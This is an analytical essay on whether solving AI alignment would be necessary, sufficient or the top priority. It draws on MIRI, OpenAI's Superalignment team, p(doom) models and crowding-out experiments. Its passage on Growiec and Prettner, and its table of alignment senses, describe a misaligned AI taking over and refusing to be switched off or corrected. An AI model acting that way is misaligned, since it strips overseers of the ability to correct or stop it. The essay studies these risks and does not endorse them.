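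Großmann ends by warning that waiting for a solution may delay measures that people already need. This would be a good objection to someone who wanted everything else to wait for alignment research, but it fits MIRI badly because MIRI is asking for a drastic measure now. Großmann differs from MIRI in arguing that nobody can give a general guarantee that a complex AI system will stay aligned wherever people use it. If he is right, and if "solved" requires such a guarantee, then MIRI is in effect asking for a permanent halt.

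His argument that alignment wouldn't be enough doesn't depend on how he reads MIRI. In one of his examples, a small group of hackers is trying to attack unfamiliar software. An aligned AI could explain how the software is built, interpret its logs and adapt existing code. Each answer might be acceptable on its own, but together they could make the attack possible. He also cites studies in which groups of AI agents behaved worse than their members' training would suggest, though he concedes that none of them established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The studies therefore show that safety training doesn't reliably carry over to groups, but they don't establish that perfect alignment would also fail to carry over.

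### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

In the announcement, OpenAI limited its claims about alignment. It wrote that managing the risks of superintelligence "will require, among other things, new institutions for governance" as well as a solution to alignment. Those are two requirements, and "among other things" implies that there are more. OpenAI also said the team's work was in addition to existing work on misuse, economic disruption, disinformation, bias, overreliance and other risks. It called alignment "one of the most important unsolved technical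 problems of our time", which ranks it highly, but only among technical problems and not necessarily first.

Two news articles kept this distinction and were fair on this point. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* reported that the team would complement OpenAI's other projects and listed the risks those projects dealt with. DailyAI's *OpenAI plans to increase research efforts on "superintelligent" AI* gave a shorter list but also said that the existing work would continue.

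AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) wrongly reported that the new team's own work would revolve around making current models safer and reducing misuse, economic disruption, disinformation and bias. OpenAI had listed these as things other people were working on. The mistake makes alignment seem to include every other problem on the list, so solving alignment would seem to be enough.

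Engadget's *OpenAI is forming a team to rein in superintelligent AI* left out the sentence about new institutions and the paragraph about other risks. It described the team's job as managing the risks of superintelligence, though OpenAI had said that this would take more than alignment. The article then criticised OpenAI for drawing attention to hypothetical dangers when policymakers needed to address labour, misinformation and copyright. It didn't mention that OpenAI had named economic disruption and disinformation in the same announcement, but it did report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called regulation "essential".

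Engadget misread the announcement's scope, but that doesn't refute its criticism. A company can list every risk in its final paragraphs and still turn the public's attention to one of them by emphasizing it. We can't tell from the announcement's wording whether that happened.

According to *What is superalignment?*, OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team in May 2024, after Sutskever, Leike and other safety researchers had left, so the four-year plan ran for about ten months. This doesn't change what OpenAI meant in 2023, but it is a reason to be careful about treating an announced budget as proof of a speaker's priorities, since the budget may be dropped after the people who asked for it leave. OpenAI's later *How we think about safety and alignment* lists "societal disruption" as a type of risk in its own right, including inequality and the danger that authoritarian regimes might pull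 ahead.

### Does good news about alignment mean less risk?

If people think alignment is all we need, they should become much more optimistic about the future when alignment looks easier. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports some changes of mind. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative research on keeping AI under human control, and thinks current strategies will be enough. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

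Dalrymple's new figure assumes no further progress on alignment, so he is saying that humanity would probably survive even if research stopped where it is. If solving alignment takes more than people have already done, this conflicts with the claim that we lose unless we solve it. He has come to doubt that solving alignment is necessary, which is different from hearing "necessary" as "enough".

Good news about alignment can also legitimately lower an estimate of extinction, because misaligned AI is the main way AI might kill everyone. It would be a mistake to lower the chance of every other bad outcome along with it. Suppose a forecaster thinks misaligned AI has a 45% chance of causing extinction, and that if it doesn't, there is a 30% chance of a permanent dictatorship. The total chance of a bad outcome is 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.3, or 61.5%. If the chance of extinction falls to 6%, the total is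 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.3, or 34.2%. The chance of extinction has fallen by 87%, but the chance of a bad outcome has fallen by only 44%. The chance of dictatorship has risen from 16.5% to 28.2%, because humanity is more likely to survive long enough to face it.

This makes it important to check what each estimate covers. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, has written that existential risk from misalignment alone could come down to 7%, assuming international coordination and heavy spending on safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a figure of 25% for things going "really, really badly", which could include much more than extinction. Anyone comparing these figures with Dalrymple's would be comparing estimates of three different things.

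Several of the researchers Transformer quotes also distinguish between whether people can solve alignment and whether they will. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks that safe, aligned AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. On his view, achieving alignment requires governance. Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, says that just because the problem is solvable doesn't mean it has been solved, and that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because their models aren't yet superhuman.

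### Complaints from inside the field

Some people who write about AI safety think their own colleagues overrate alignment. The forum essay *Is AI Alignment Enough?* begins with the complaint that almost everyone its author sees in the field believes that working on alignment is "the key" to a safe future. The essay argues that even if someone achieved alignment today, laboratories that don't care about safety would still build a dangerous AI, so the people with the aligned AI would need a plan to stop them. Others have made similar complaints, arguing that races between developers and the concentration of power could follow even if alignment succeeded.

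These complaints are evidence that insiders have noticed a problem, but not good evidence of how common it is, since "almost everyone I see" is an impression rather than a count. It's also unclear whether anyone has misread anything, because many people in the field may really believe that alignment is the key, and have good reasons for it.

The essay's author then claims that a different condition, "human alignment," is both necessary and sufficient. It means ensuring that humanity never builds an AI capable of killing a billion people unless the AI can do something worth the risk and someone can prove beforehand that it is aligned. But this condition is sufficient mainly because of how the author defines it. If "human alignment" includes stopping every dangerous project, then preventing disaster is already part of achieving it.

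### One word for several problems

Two people can also agree or disagree about whether solving alignment would be enough merely because they mean different things by "alignment".

*Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three things that researchers call alignment. "Task reliability" means that an AI does what its developers want. "Social judiciousness" means that, in the settings where people use it, an AI doesn't create or worsen harmful social trends. "Takeover avoidance" means that a very capable AI doesn't work towards undesirable real-world effects, such as removing human control.

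Carlsmith contrasts his own definition with a far more demanding one, "complete alignment", in which an AI fully shares the values people would endorse after ideal reflection. He doesn't think anyone needs this to get the main benefits of superintelligence. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also use "aligned" broadly, for an AI whose goals are compatible with the long-run flourishing of humankind.

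The table shows what could still go wrong if somebody solved alignment in each of these senses.

| Sense of "alignment" | What solving it achieves | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | AI does what its developers want | The developers want something harmful |
| Takeover avoidance | AI doesn't work towards undesirable effects | People use AI to seize power |
| Carlsmith's "solving" | Someone can safely use superintelligent agents | A rival's AI goes rogue, or the owner uses the agents badly |
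| Complete alignment | AI fully shares people's ideal values | A rival builds an AI without those values |
| Growiec and Prettner's sense | AI's goals are compatible with human flourishing | The goals stop being compatible, and the AI resists correction |
| Social judiciousness | AI doesn't create or worsen harmful social trends | Very little that AI causes, since social harm counts as misalignment |

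The widest definitions of alignment can make "alignment is enough" true without making it useful. Großmann imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. By the standards of the time, people might reasonably have called the AI aligned. If transformers later did severe damage to society, anyone who defines alignment by its consequences would have to say that the AI had been misaligned all along. On that definition, things can't go badly once alignment is solved, because a bad outcome would prove that it hadn't been solved. But nobody could know that they had solved it until they knew how everything had turned out.

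In its account of its own history, MIRI describes the problem as aligning smarter-than-human AI "with human values", which is broader than making AI do what its developers intend. If MIRI meant alignment in this broader sense, it could more reasonably think that development could safely resume once the problem is solved, because an AI with good values might refuse to help a dictator. A reader who understands alignment in the narrower sense could take MIRI to be making a much less plausible claim.

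The priority reading is ambiguous in the same way, because progress on one kind of alignment can set back another. Jha and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that maximises clicks, as its designers wanted, but makes society more polarised. It achieves task reliability but not social judiciousness. Similarly, training a language model to state fewer falsehoods could reduce misinformation, but people who worry about AI takeover may object if the training also makes the model more capable. So a funder who hears that alignment should come first still doesn't know which research to fund.

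Lawmakers have the same problem. Jha and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act mentions alignment with human intent without separating these senses. They worry that officials who ask for an alignment audit could get a test for demographic bias when they want to know whether the model can copy itself, or the other way round. They want researchers to tell policymakers which kind of alignment they mean.

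### People who do put alignment first

Some speakers do rank alignment highly, and people who notice this aren't misreading them. OpenAI did so in 2023, reasoning that existing methods depend on people supervising AI and that people won't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Carlsmith puts alignment at the centre of his work because he thinks safe, superintelligent help could make many other problems easier to deal with, including governance and the safety of later AI systems. He also thinks people may build superintelligent agents soon, even if it would be better not to. His readers can fairly conclude that alignment matters a great deal to him, but not that he thinks it would be enough.

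Growiec and Prettner argue that the world spends alarmingly little on AI safety and alignment research. They imagine a planner who acts for the good of everyone and weighs faster economic growth against the risk of human extinction. Under realistic assumptions about people's attitudes to risk, the planner would pay a great deal to make extinction less likely, even if it was already unlikely.

They also think that alignment is especially hard, partly because there is no room for trial and error. Once a misaligned AI was in charge, it wouldn't let anyone switch it off or reprogram it. Garriga-Alonso disagrees, based on how AI has developed so far. Transformer quotes him as saying that developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes, because progress is smooth and no new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone else. If he is right, alignment is more likely to succeed and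 so less likely to be the bottleneck. Leike also values being able to improve safeguards step by step, but his remark about "easy mode" is a reminder that nobody has yet tried this with superhuman systems.

Growiec and Prettner give a formula for the chance of "doom", by which they mean human extinction or permanent disempowerment:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI capable of doing all economically valuable work arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions, and p₃ the chance that it is misaligned when it does. p₄ is the chance that an AI with good goals isn't "corrigible", meaning it can't correct those goals as it learns more, or keep them intact as it improves itself. If p₃ and p₄ are both zero, so is p(doom). Alignment and corrigibility are therefore sufficient together in the formula, but only because it leaves out accidents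 and deliberate misuse. Growiec and Prettner say the total risk is higher for that reason.

The formula can also show which change would help most. The next table starts from two of their example scenarios and lowers one probability at a time by ten percentage points. In scenario A, all four probabilities are 50%. In scenario B, the AI is certain to arrive and has an 80% chance of taking over, while misalignment and a lack of corrigibility each have a 10% chance.

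| Change | p(doom) in scenario A | p(doom) in scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 15.2% |
| AI less likely to arrive | 15.0% | 13.7% |
| Takeover less likely | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| Misalignment less likely | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| Lack of corrigibility less likely | 17.5% | 8.0% |

In scenario A, preventing a takeover, or preventing the AI from arriving at all, helps three times as much as the same improvement in alignment. In scenario B, improving alignment and improving corrigibility help equally and more than any other change, and each helps almost four times as much as making a takeover less likely. Two people who accept the same formula and nearly the same overall risk can therefore disagree about whether alignment is the bottleneck.

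Neither column includes the cost of each change. The planner's willingness to pay applies to anything that makes doom less likely, not just alignment research. Growiec and Prettner say that if nobody could reduce the risk of extinction to zero, the planner might prefer not to develop this kind of AI at all.

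## Does stressing one condition lower concern for the others?

The mistake of thinking that alignment is enough, or that it should come first, does most damage when it draws support away from other work that a good future needs. Researchers use the term "crowding out" when attention to one measure lowers concern or support for another. The best-known complaint of this kind about AI is that focusing on hypothetical catastrophes takes attention and resources away from the harms AI is causing now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this the "distraction argument". The AI researcher Timnit Gebru goes further and sees talk of existential risk as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

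Psychologists have two opposing ideas about how worries affect each other. On the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have limited emotional energy for worrying, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. On the "affect generalisation" hypothesis, worrying more about one threat makes people worry more about others too.

The COVID-19 pandemic gave people a large new worry almost overnight, which let researchers compare how attention and worry respond to a new threat. In *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) studied six metropolitan areas in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change, but worry about the two threats tended to rise together. Sisco and colleagues conclude that attention may be finite, but that evidence for a finite pool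 of worry is limited.

If AI is similar, people who hear a lot about alignment could stay just as worried about a seizure of power but spend less time thinking about it. A survey that measured only worry would not detect this drop in attention.

### What warnings about extinction do to other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening text, that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk. Other groups read about immediate dangers or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the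 texts would differ in content but not in style.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. "Capability" meant how likely they thought AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" meant how likely the problem was in the next ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it happened.

The existential-risk headlines made people more concerned about existential risk. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they tested many hypotheses at once.

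| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is clearly more than chance. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. If the fall is real, people who had read about extinction came to see immediate harms as less serious, as the distraction argument predicts. But it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The unadjusted p-value there (0.45) implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall of 0.42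 looks unlikely, though a very small one is still possible.

In the third experiment, participants also rated immediate harms above existential ones for both capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The experiments measured ratings, and someone can rate every danger nine out of ten but can't give each one most of a budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

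The comparison was also between distant and present harms, not between alignment and other conditions for a good future. Most people already have views about job losses and misinformation. Fewer have thought about a small group seizing power with obedient AI, so concern about that may be easier to lower or raise.

A vivid account of one danger may even help people think of others. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) sorted the harms that participants named into 17 types. Three types made up 79% of the control group's answers. On a standard measure of diversity, that group's answers were as varied as if they had been spread evenly over about 5 types, compared with about 13 for people who had discussed a story interactively. A slogan about alignment gives listeners much less detail to think about than a story does.

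### Attention and money in 2023

Interest in existential risk from AI rose sharply in the spring of 2023, after the release of GPT-4, an open letter calling for a pause in training, and a statement on extinction risk signed by leading researchers and executives. If such warnings crowd out other concerns, people working on current harms should have lost attention or support. Later that year, an AI governance analyst looked for signs of this and found few.

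Google searches for most of the researchers and organisations concerned with current harms held steady or rose. When the analyst tried to control for general interest in AI, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright, but also with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. For most other topics, the association was indistinguishable from zero.

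Funding didn't obviously fall either. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $0.57 million over five years. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November fits the distraction argument better, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk.

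The analyst, who is closer to the existential-risk side of the debate, admits that each piece of evidence is weak. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so a change of mood in spring might not have affected their decisions by August. Interest in AI of every kind was also growing, and groups working on current harms might have grown faster without the competition.

Some writers on AI risk think such results are unsurprising. They argue that learning about a new danger of AI doesn't normally make people think its other dangers are smaller. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who once accepted the distraction argument, has said he was wrong about it. He thinks campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics have often benefited from each other, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

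But people who defend this view make an exception for conflicts between existential dangers. Someone who focuses on one disaster may propose a solution that makes another more likely. Confining advanced AI to a few monitored sites, as MIRI proposes, could make it easier to prevent a rogue AI, but might also give more power to whoever runs the sites. Spreading the technology widely could distribute that power but make a rogue AI harder to prevent. In such cases, a person could become more worried about both dangers and still withdraw support from measures against one of them.

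### A small remedy can displace a large one

The evidence of crowding out is stronger when people choose between policies. In American experiments published in 2019, participants imagined they were policymakers who could introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could also introduce a "nudge", a rule that would put households on a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. These participants could choose both.

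In the first experiment, with 201 participants, 70% supported the tax when it was the only option, and 55% did when the nudge was also available. A larger repeat found a smaller drop, from 72% to 63%, which could have been due to chance. In another experiment, the researchers stressed how much the tax would raise the cost of living. Offering the energy nudge as well cut support for the tax from 45% to 26%, but when the nudge was to save for retirement, support was 44%. A nudge seems to have reduced support for the tax only when both addressed the same problem, so reluctance to adopt two policies at once doesn't fully explain the drop.

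The effect also ran in only one direction. In an experiment that changed the order of the decisions, 61% supported the tax when they decided on it first, compared with 43% when they decided on the nudge first. Support for the nudge was about the same in either order. Expertise didn't prevent the effect. Among graduates of a public policy school, over half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy, support for the tax fell from 76% to 59%.

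Participants generally rated the nudge at least as effective as the tax, although the nudge would cut emissions far less. In the last experiment, the researchers told one group how little the nudge would achieve.

| What participants saw | Supported the tax | Supported the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Tax first | 70% | 78% |
| Nudge first | 60% | 82% |
| Nudge first, with its small effect explained | 72% | 79% |
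| Nudge first, with a reminder that the tax could fund cuts in other taxes | 73% | 84% |

The first drop, from 70% to 60%, was not quite statistically significant, but both kinds of information significantly raised support for the tax. Explaining the nudge's limits didn't significantly reduce support for the nudge.

Even people who knew that the tax was more effective became less willing to introduce it when the nudge was available, so false beliefs about the nudge can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect that people want to avoid a painful measure and are tempted to exaggerate what a painless one can do, which is harder when they can see the facts as they choose.

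Alignment could play the same role as the nudge. Many voters may see it as a technical job that someone else will do, while limits on who can control powerful AI would bring political conflict and costs for business. But the experiments involved hypothetical decisions about energy and pensions, and alignment research may not seem cheap or easy to everyone.

### Why learning about geoengineering mostly doesn't have this effect

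Climate researchers similarly worry that people who learn about geoengineering will lose interest in cutting emissions. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, and carbon removal would take carbon dioxide out of the air. Researchers call this loss of interest moral hazard, a term from insurance, where a homeowner with a fire policy may take less care to prevent fires.

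Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, looked for the effect in 2,284 Americans. One group read about solar geoengineering, another about ordinary ways to limit climate change, and a third about racism. Everyone also read about abortion and gene editing, to hide the study's purpose. Participants could then donate money earned in the experiment to climate charities and click on links to climate petitions. They also said whether they supported a carbon tax and intended to cut their own emissions. Reading about geoengineering had no significant effect on any of this, and further tests gave evidence against a meaningfully large one.

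Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect*, report an experiment on about 340,000 Facebook users. In most cases, people shown messages about solar geoengineering or carbon removal were about as willing to support a large American environmental charity as people shown ordinary climate messages. The exceptions involved "extreme messengers and framings".

Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,509 Americans for *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* and likewise found that reading about solar geoengineering had no significant average effect on support for cutting emissions. People who read about it became less confident that technology could solve global warming without large cuts in emissions, and more likely to think that, without cuts now, people might have to use unproven and harmful technologies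 later.

Earlier studies have had mixed results. Raimi and colleagues found in 2019 that support for cutting emissions fell when people read a very optimistic description of geoengineering, which suggested that they wouldn't have to do much more about climate change. According to Antoan and colleagues, a more moderate description in that study had no such effect. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo say instead that support fell whichever description people read, though the size and significance of the fall varied. A German study found that people became more willing to pay to offset emissions after learning about solar geoengineering. Results for carbon removal are also mixed.

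Some experts are more worried than these results suggest. Hiar (2024) reports in *Carbon removal experts* that researchers who study carbon removal think it could discourage efforts to cut emissions. They may be thinking of governments and companies, which surveys of the public don't cover. They could also be misjudging other people. In a game described by Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, players acting as citizens showed no moral hazard, but players acting as policymakers partly expected citizens to show it.

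Some displacement may also be rational. In the economic model in *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), geoengineering lowers temperatures, which reduces the optimal carbon tax and slows the move to green energy. It also slows research on carbon removal. But if geoengineering might suddenly stop, carbon removal becomes more valuable, because it is the only technology in the model that can reduce the carbon that has built up. A rational planner who has one remedy may therefore want less or more of a second, depending on which problems the first leaves unsolved.

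### Is alignment a danger or a remedy?

These results might differ because naming a danger leaves other concerns intact, while offering a partial remedy displaces other remedies. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, which named a danger, and the energy nudge, which was a remedy, both fit this hypothesis. Geoengineering doesn't fit as well, because it is also a remedy and information about it mostly had no such effect.

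A narrower version of the hypothesis fits better. Perhaps a remedy displaces others only if people think it would mostly solve the same problem at little cost to them. Many participants seem to have seen the nudge that way. A balanced account of spraying acid into the stratosphere makes it sound more like another danger, while Raimi and colleagues' optimistic account made it sound like a solution.

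The experiments also differ in whether participants could choose the other remedy. In the first carbon-tax experiments, everyone read about the nudge, including those who could choose only the tax. Support for the tax fell when people could also adopt the nudge, so reading about it can't explain the drop. Participants in the geoengineering experiments learned about a remedy but didn't get to decide whether anyone should use it. Being able to choose a remedy may matter more than how good it sounds.

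People present alignment both in warnings of danger ("Unless we solve alignment, we lose") and as a remedy ("Alignment is how we make AI safe"). A listener who takes the warning to mean that alignment is enough has mistaken it for a remedy that leaves little for anyone else to do.

That listener could reasonably lose interest in other work as alignment improves. But in the earlier example with three necessary conditions, cutting the risk of a seizure of power by 0.1 adds 0.027 to the chance of success if the probability of alignment is 0.3, and twice that, 0.054, if it is 0.6. People who understand that all three conditions are necessary should therefore value the other work more as alignment improves.

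Someone who thinks alignment is enough might value other work only as a backup that could save us if alignment fails. Raising the backup's chance of working by 0.1 adds 0.07 to the overall chance of success if alignment has a 0.3 chance of succeeding, but only 0.04 if alignment has a 0.6 chance, so good news about alignment would make this person less interested in the backup.

A direct test of the hypothesis could give four groups different texts after everyone had read the same short account of how a small group might use AI to seize power:

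1. A general description of AI.
2. A warning that misaligned AI could escape human control.
3. The same warning, plus a description of alignment research as a promising remedy.
4. The third text, plus a sentence saying that aligned AI could still help a small group seize power.

Participants would rate their worry about a seizure of power and vote on a law limiting who can control powerful AI. Half of each group could also vote to fund alignment research, to separate the effect of learning about a remedy from that of being able to choose it. Everyone would then divide a small sum of real money between charities working on the different dangers, and say whether we could still lose after somebody solved alignment.

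If the hypothesis is right, the second group should support the law about as much as the first. The third should support it less but worry just as much about a seizure of power, and the fourth group's support should recover. If the effect depends on having a choice, support should fall only among people who could also fund alignment research. If support falls among people who still say we could lose after solving alignment, the sufficiency reading can't be the whole cause.

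The study would need about 390 people in each of the eight half-groups, or roughly 3,100 in all, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a real fall in support from 60% to 50%. It would need about twice as many people to show that a fall of this size depends on having the choice.

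## Which ways of speaking prevent the misreading?

One text in the proposed study says that aligned AI could still help a small group seize power. Any speaker can add a sentence like that, and it should stop people from thinking that alignment is enough. But they may still think that alignment should come first, so speakers often have to guard against the two misreadings separately.

The table lists eight ways to prevent the misreading. Researchers have tested the first two directly, but on health news, not on claims about AI.

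| Practice | Misreading it guards against | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that solving alignment would not be enough | Sufficiency | Direct tests |
| Putting the qualifier in the headline or summary | Whichever one the qualifier addresses | Direct tests |
| Naming another necessary condition in the same sentence | Both | Related experiments |
| Stating the question | Both | Related experiments |
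| Marking the limits of one's expertise | Both | Related experiments |
| Choosing negative wording | Sufficiency | Related experiments |
| Stating necessity, sufficiency and priority as separate claims | Both | Argument |
| Asking readers what they understood | Both | Argument |

### Saying that alignment would not be enough

"Unless we solve alignment, we lose, and solving it would not be enough" rules out the reading that alignment is enough, because the listener no longer has to guess what the speaker thinks would happen if somebody solved it. The listener could still take the sentence to mean that alignment matters most.

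A speaker may worry that admitting this will reduce support for alignment research. The carbon-tax experiments are mildly reassuring, since explaining the energy nudge's limits didn't significantly lower support for the nudge.

Science writers rarely include caveats, and seem to have similar worries about them. Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* that writers expect readers to find caveats confusing or dull. To test this, they showed people nine short health stories based on real press releases. Some stories had no caveat, some ended with a call for more research, and some also gave a reason for that call. One group of 99 people rated how cautious the researchers seemed, and another 99 rated how easy the stories were to understand, both from 0 to 100.

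| Version of the story | Researchers' caution | Ease of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| No caveat | 41 | 82 |
| Call for more research | 57 | 81 |
| Call for more research, with a reason | 62 | 81 |

Readers noticed the caveats. In another group, the caveats lowered ratings of the researchers' confidence by about 14 points, or 19 when they came with a reason. The caveats changed ratings of interest by less than half a point. In a later experiment with longer stories, some on appealing topics and some on dull ones, the topic changed interest by 10 points on average and the caveat by 0.2.

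Caveats that made no sense also lowered readers' ratings of the researchers' confidence, by about 6 points. For example, one story reported that testosterone reduces people's ability to read others' feelings, then gave as a caveat that it also increased activity in a certain part of the brain, which isn't a limitation. When stories called the same facts exciting, they had no such effect.

Bott and colleagues conclude that writers should include a caveat even if many readers won't understand it. But when the claim is about alignment, a reader who notices only that the speaker sounds cautious might wrongly decide that the speaker isn't sure alignment is necessary. A caveat that names a danger, such as "because a small group could use obedient AI to seize power", is harder to misunderstand this way.

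Bott and colleagues also suspect that a caveat works less well in a clause beginning with "although", because readers treat such clauses as background. They didn't test this, but it is a reason to give the caveat its own main clause.

### Does the qualifier reach the public?

Caveats don't help readers if journalists cut them. Bott and colleagues asked 29 postgraduate journalism students to choose which of 16 press releases deserved a news story. The students were about as likely to choose releases with caveats as those without, and they mostly explained their choices in terms of novelty, appeal and audience size. Working journalists may be less tolerant of caveats.

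*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial in which nine British press offices sent the researchers 312 press releases shortly before publication. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers suggested adding a statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. Most of the studies couldn't, so the statement was usually a caveat. The press offices were free to refuse. The researchers then collected 2,257 news stories about the studies.

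| Press releases compared | News stories with such a statement | Press releases that led to news stories |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers suggested a statement | 15% | 53% |
| Researchers didn't suggest one | 10% | 56% |
| Final version contained a statement | 20% | 66% |
| Final version didn't contain one | Under 1% | 52% |

Only the first two rows compare randomly assigned groups, and both differences between them could be due to chance. The comparison was weak because press offices rejected some suggestions and had already written caveats of their own. About 40% of the press releases in the first group contained a statement, compared with 17% in the second.

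The last two rows show a much larger difference, but press officers chose which releases had caveats, and they may have added them to studies that would have attracted more coverage anyway. Still, most of the caveats in the news probably came from press releases, since journalists work from them. A caveat in the press release seems to have been almost necessary for a caveat in the news, but it was far from sufficient, because four out of five stories left it out.

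Neither comparison showed a clear loss of coverage. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, an earlier observational study, also found no evidence of a loss. In that study, 63% of press releases with caveats about cause and effect received news coverage, compared with 47% of those without.

Researchers analysed over two million social media posts about scientific findings and found that people shared the more uncertain ones less often. An experiment gave the same result. People can find a post interesting and still not share it. "Alignment won't be enough" might be shared more than "alignment may not be enough" because it is also a firm claim, but a speaker should only use it if they believe it.

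### Putting the qualifier in the headline or summary

According to *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations*, the press officers interviewed cared whether a caveat was present but not necessarily where it appeared. Journalists have repeatedly pointed out that the public is unlikely to read a whole article. Many people who see the claim will therefore miss a caveat in the last paragraph.

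Adams and colleagues also tested cautious headlines. For some press releases, chosen at random, they planned to suggest changes to make the headline and main claim match the strength of the evidence, such as "may increase" instead of "increases" for an observational study. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time for these press releases and 52% for the others, a small but statistically significant difference. It appeared mainly when the researchers had also planned to suggest a statement in the text, though the trial was too small to be sure that the combination mattered.

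For observational studies, 56% of news headlines were cautious when the press release's headline was, compared with 23% when it wasn't. Caution in a headline reached the news more often than a separate caveat did. That may be because "may" is only one word, whereas a sub-editor short of space might cut "necessary but not enough" to "necessary".

A speaker can at least choose the words written before the sub-editor's, such as the title of a talk, the first line of a press release and the summary of a report. A title worded to prevent the misreading will be less striking.

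### Naming another necessary condition

A speaker can guard against both misreadings by saying "We lose unless we solve alignment and stop any small group from seizing power." Listeners who take silence about a danger as denial of it can no longer infer that the speaker thinks a seizure of power would be harmless. They also have less reason to think that alignment matters most, because the speaker lists the two conditions together.

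Putting both conditions in one sentence makes the second harder to cut. Engadget could report OpenAI's plan for alignment and leave out its separate sentence about new institutions. When one sentence states both conditions, a writer has to break it up to omit the second.

But a list of two can look complete, and listeners might treat silence about a third condition as denial, as many did in the button experiments. The speaker can add "among other things" to show that the list is incomplete. Naming a second condition also gives the speaker more to defend, since anyone who doubts the danger of a coup has a reason to reject the whole sentence. And some listeners may assume that the first condition listed is the most important, so a speaker who isn't ranking them should say so or vary the order.

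### Stating the question and the limits of one's expertise

A speaker can say which question the claim answers: "People ask whether we could skip alignment and still be fine. We couldn't." The button experiments suggest that this helps, but Cariani and Rips's results don't, so it probably only partly prevents the misreading. Stating the question should also make listeners less likely to hear a claim about priority, because the speaker is replying to someone who thinks we'd be fine without alignment, not to someone deciding what to fund.

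When a speaker states a question and then answers it, people who quote the answer often leave out the question. Building the question into the claim avoids this, as in "We can't skip alignment and still be fine," because anyone who quotes that sentence has to quote the question too.

A speaker who says "I work on alignment, and I can't tell you how likely a coup is" gives listeners a reason not to treat silence about coups as denial. Mary's visible ignorance had this effect in the button experiments, but an audience may think an expert who says this is just being modest. Mentioning the job also helps keep listeners from concluding that alignment matters most, since the speaker would probably have talked about alignment either way.

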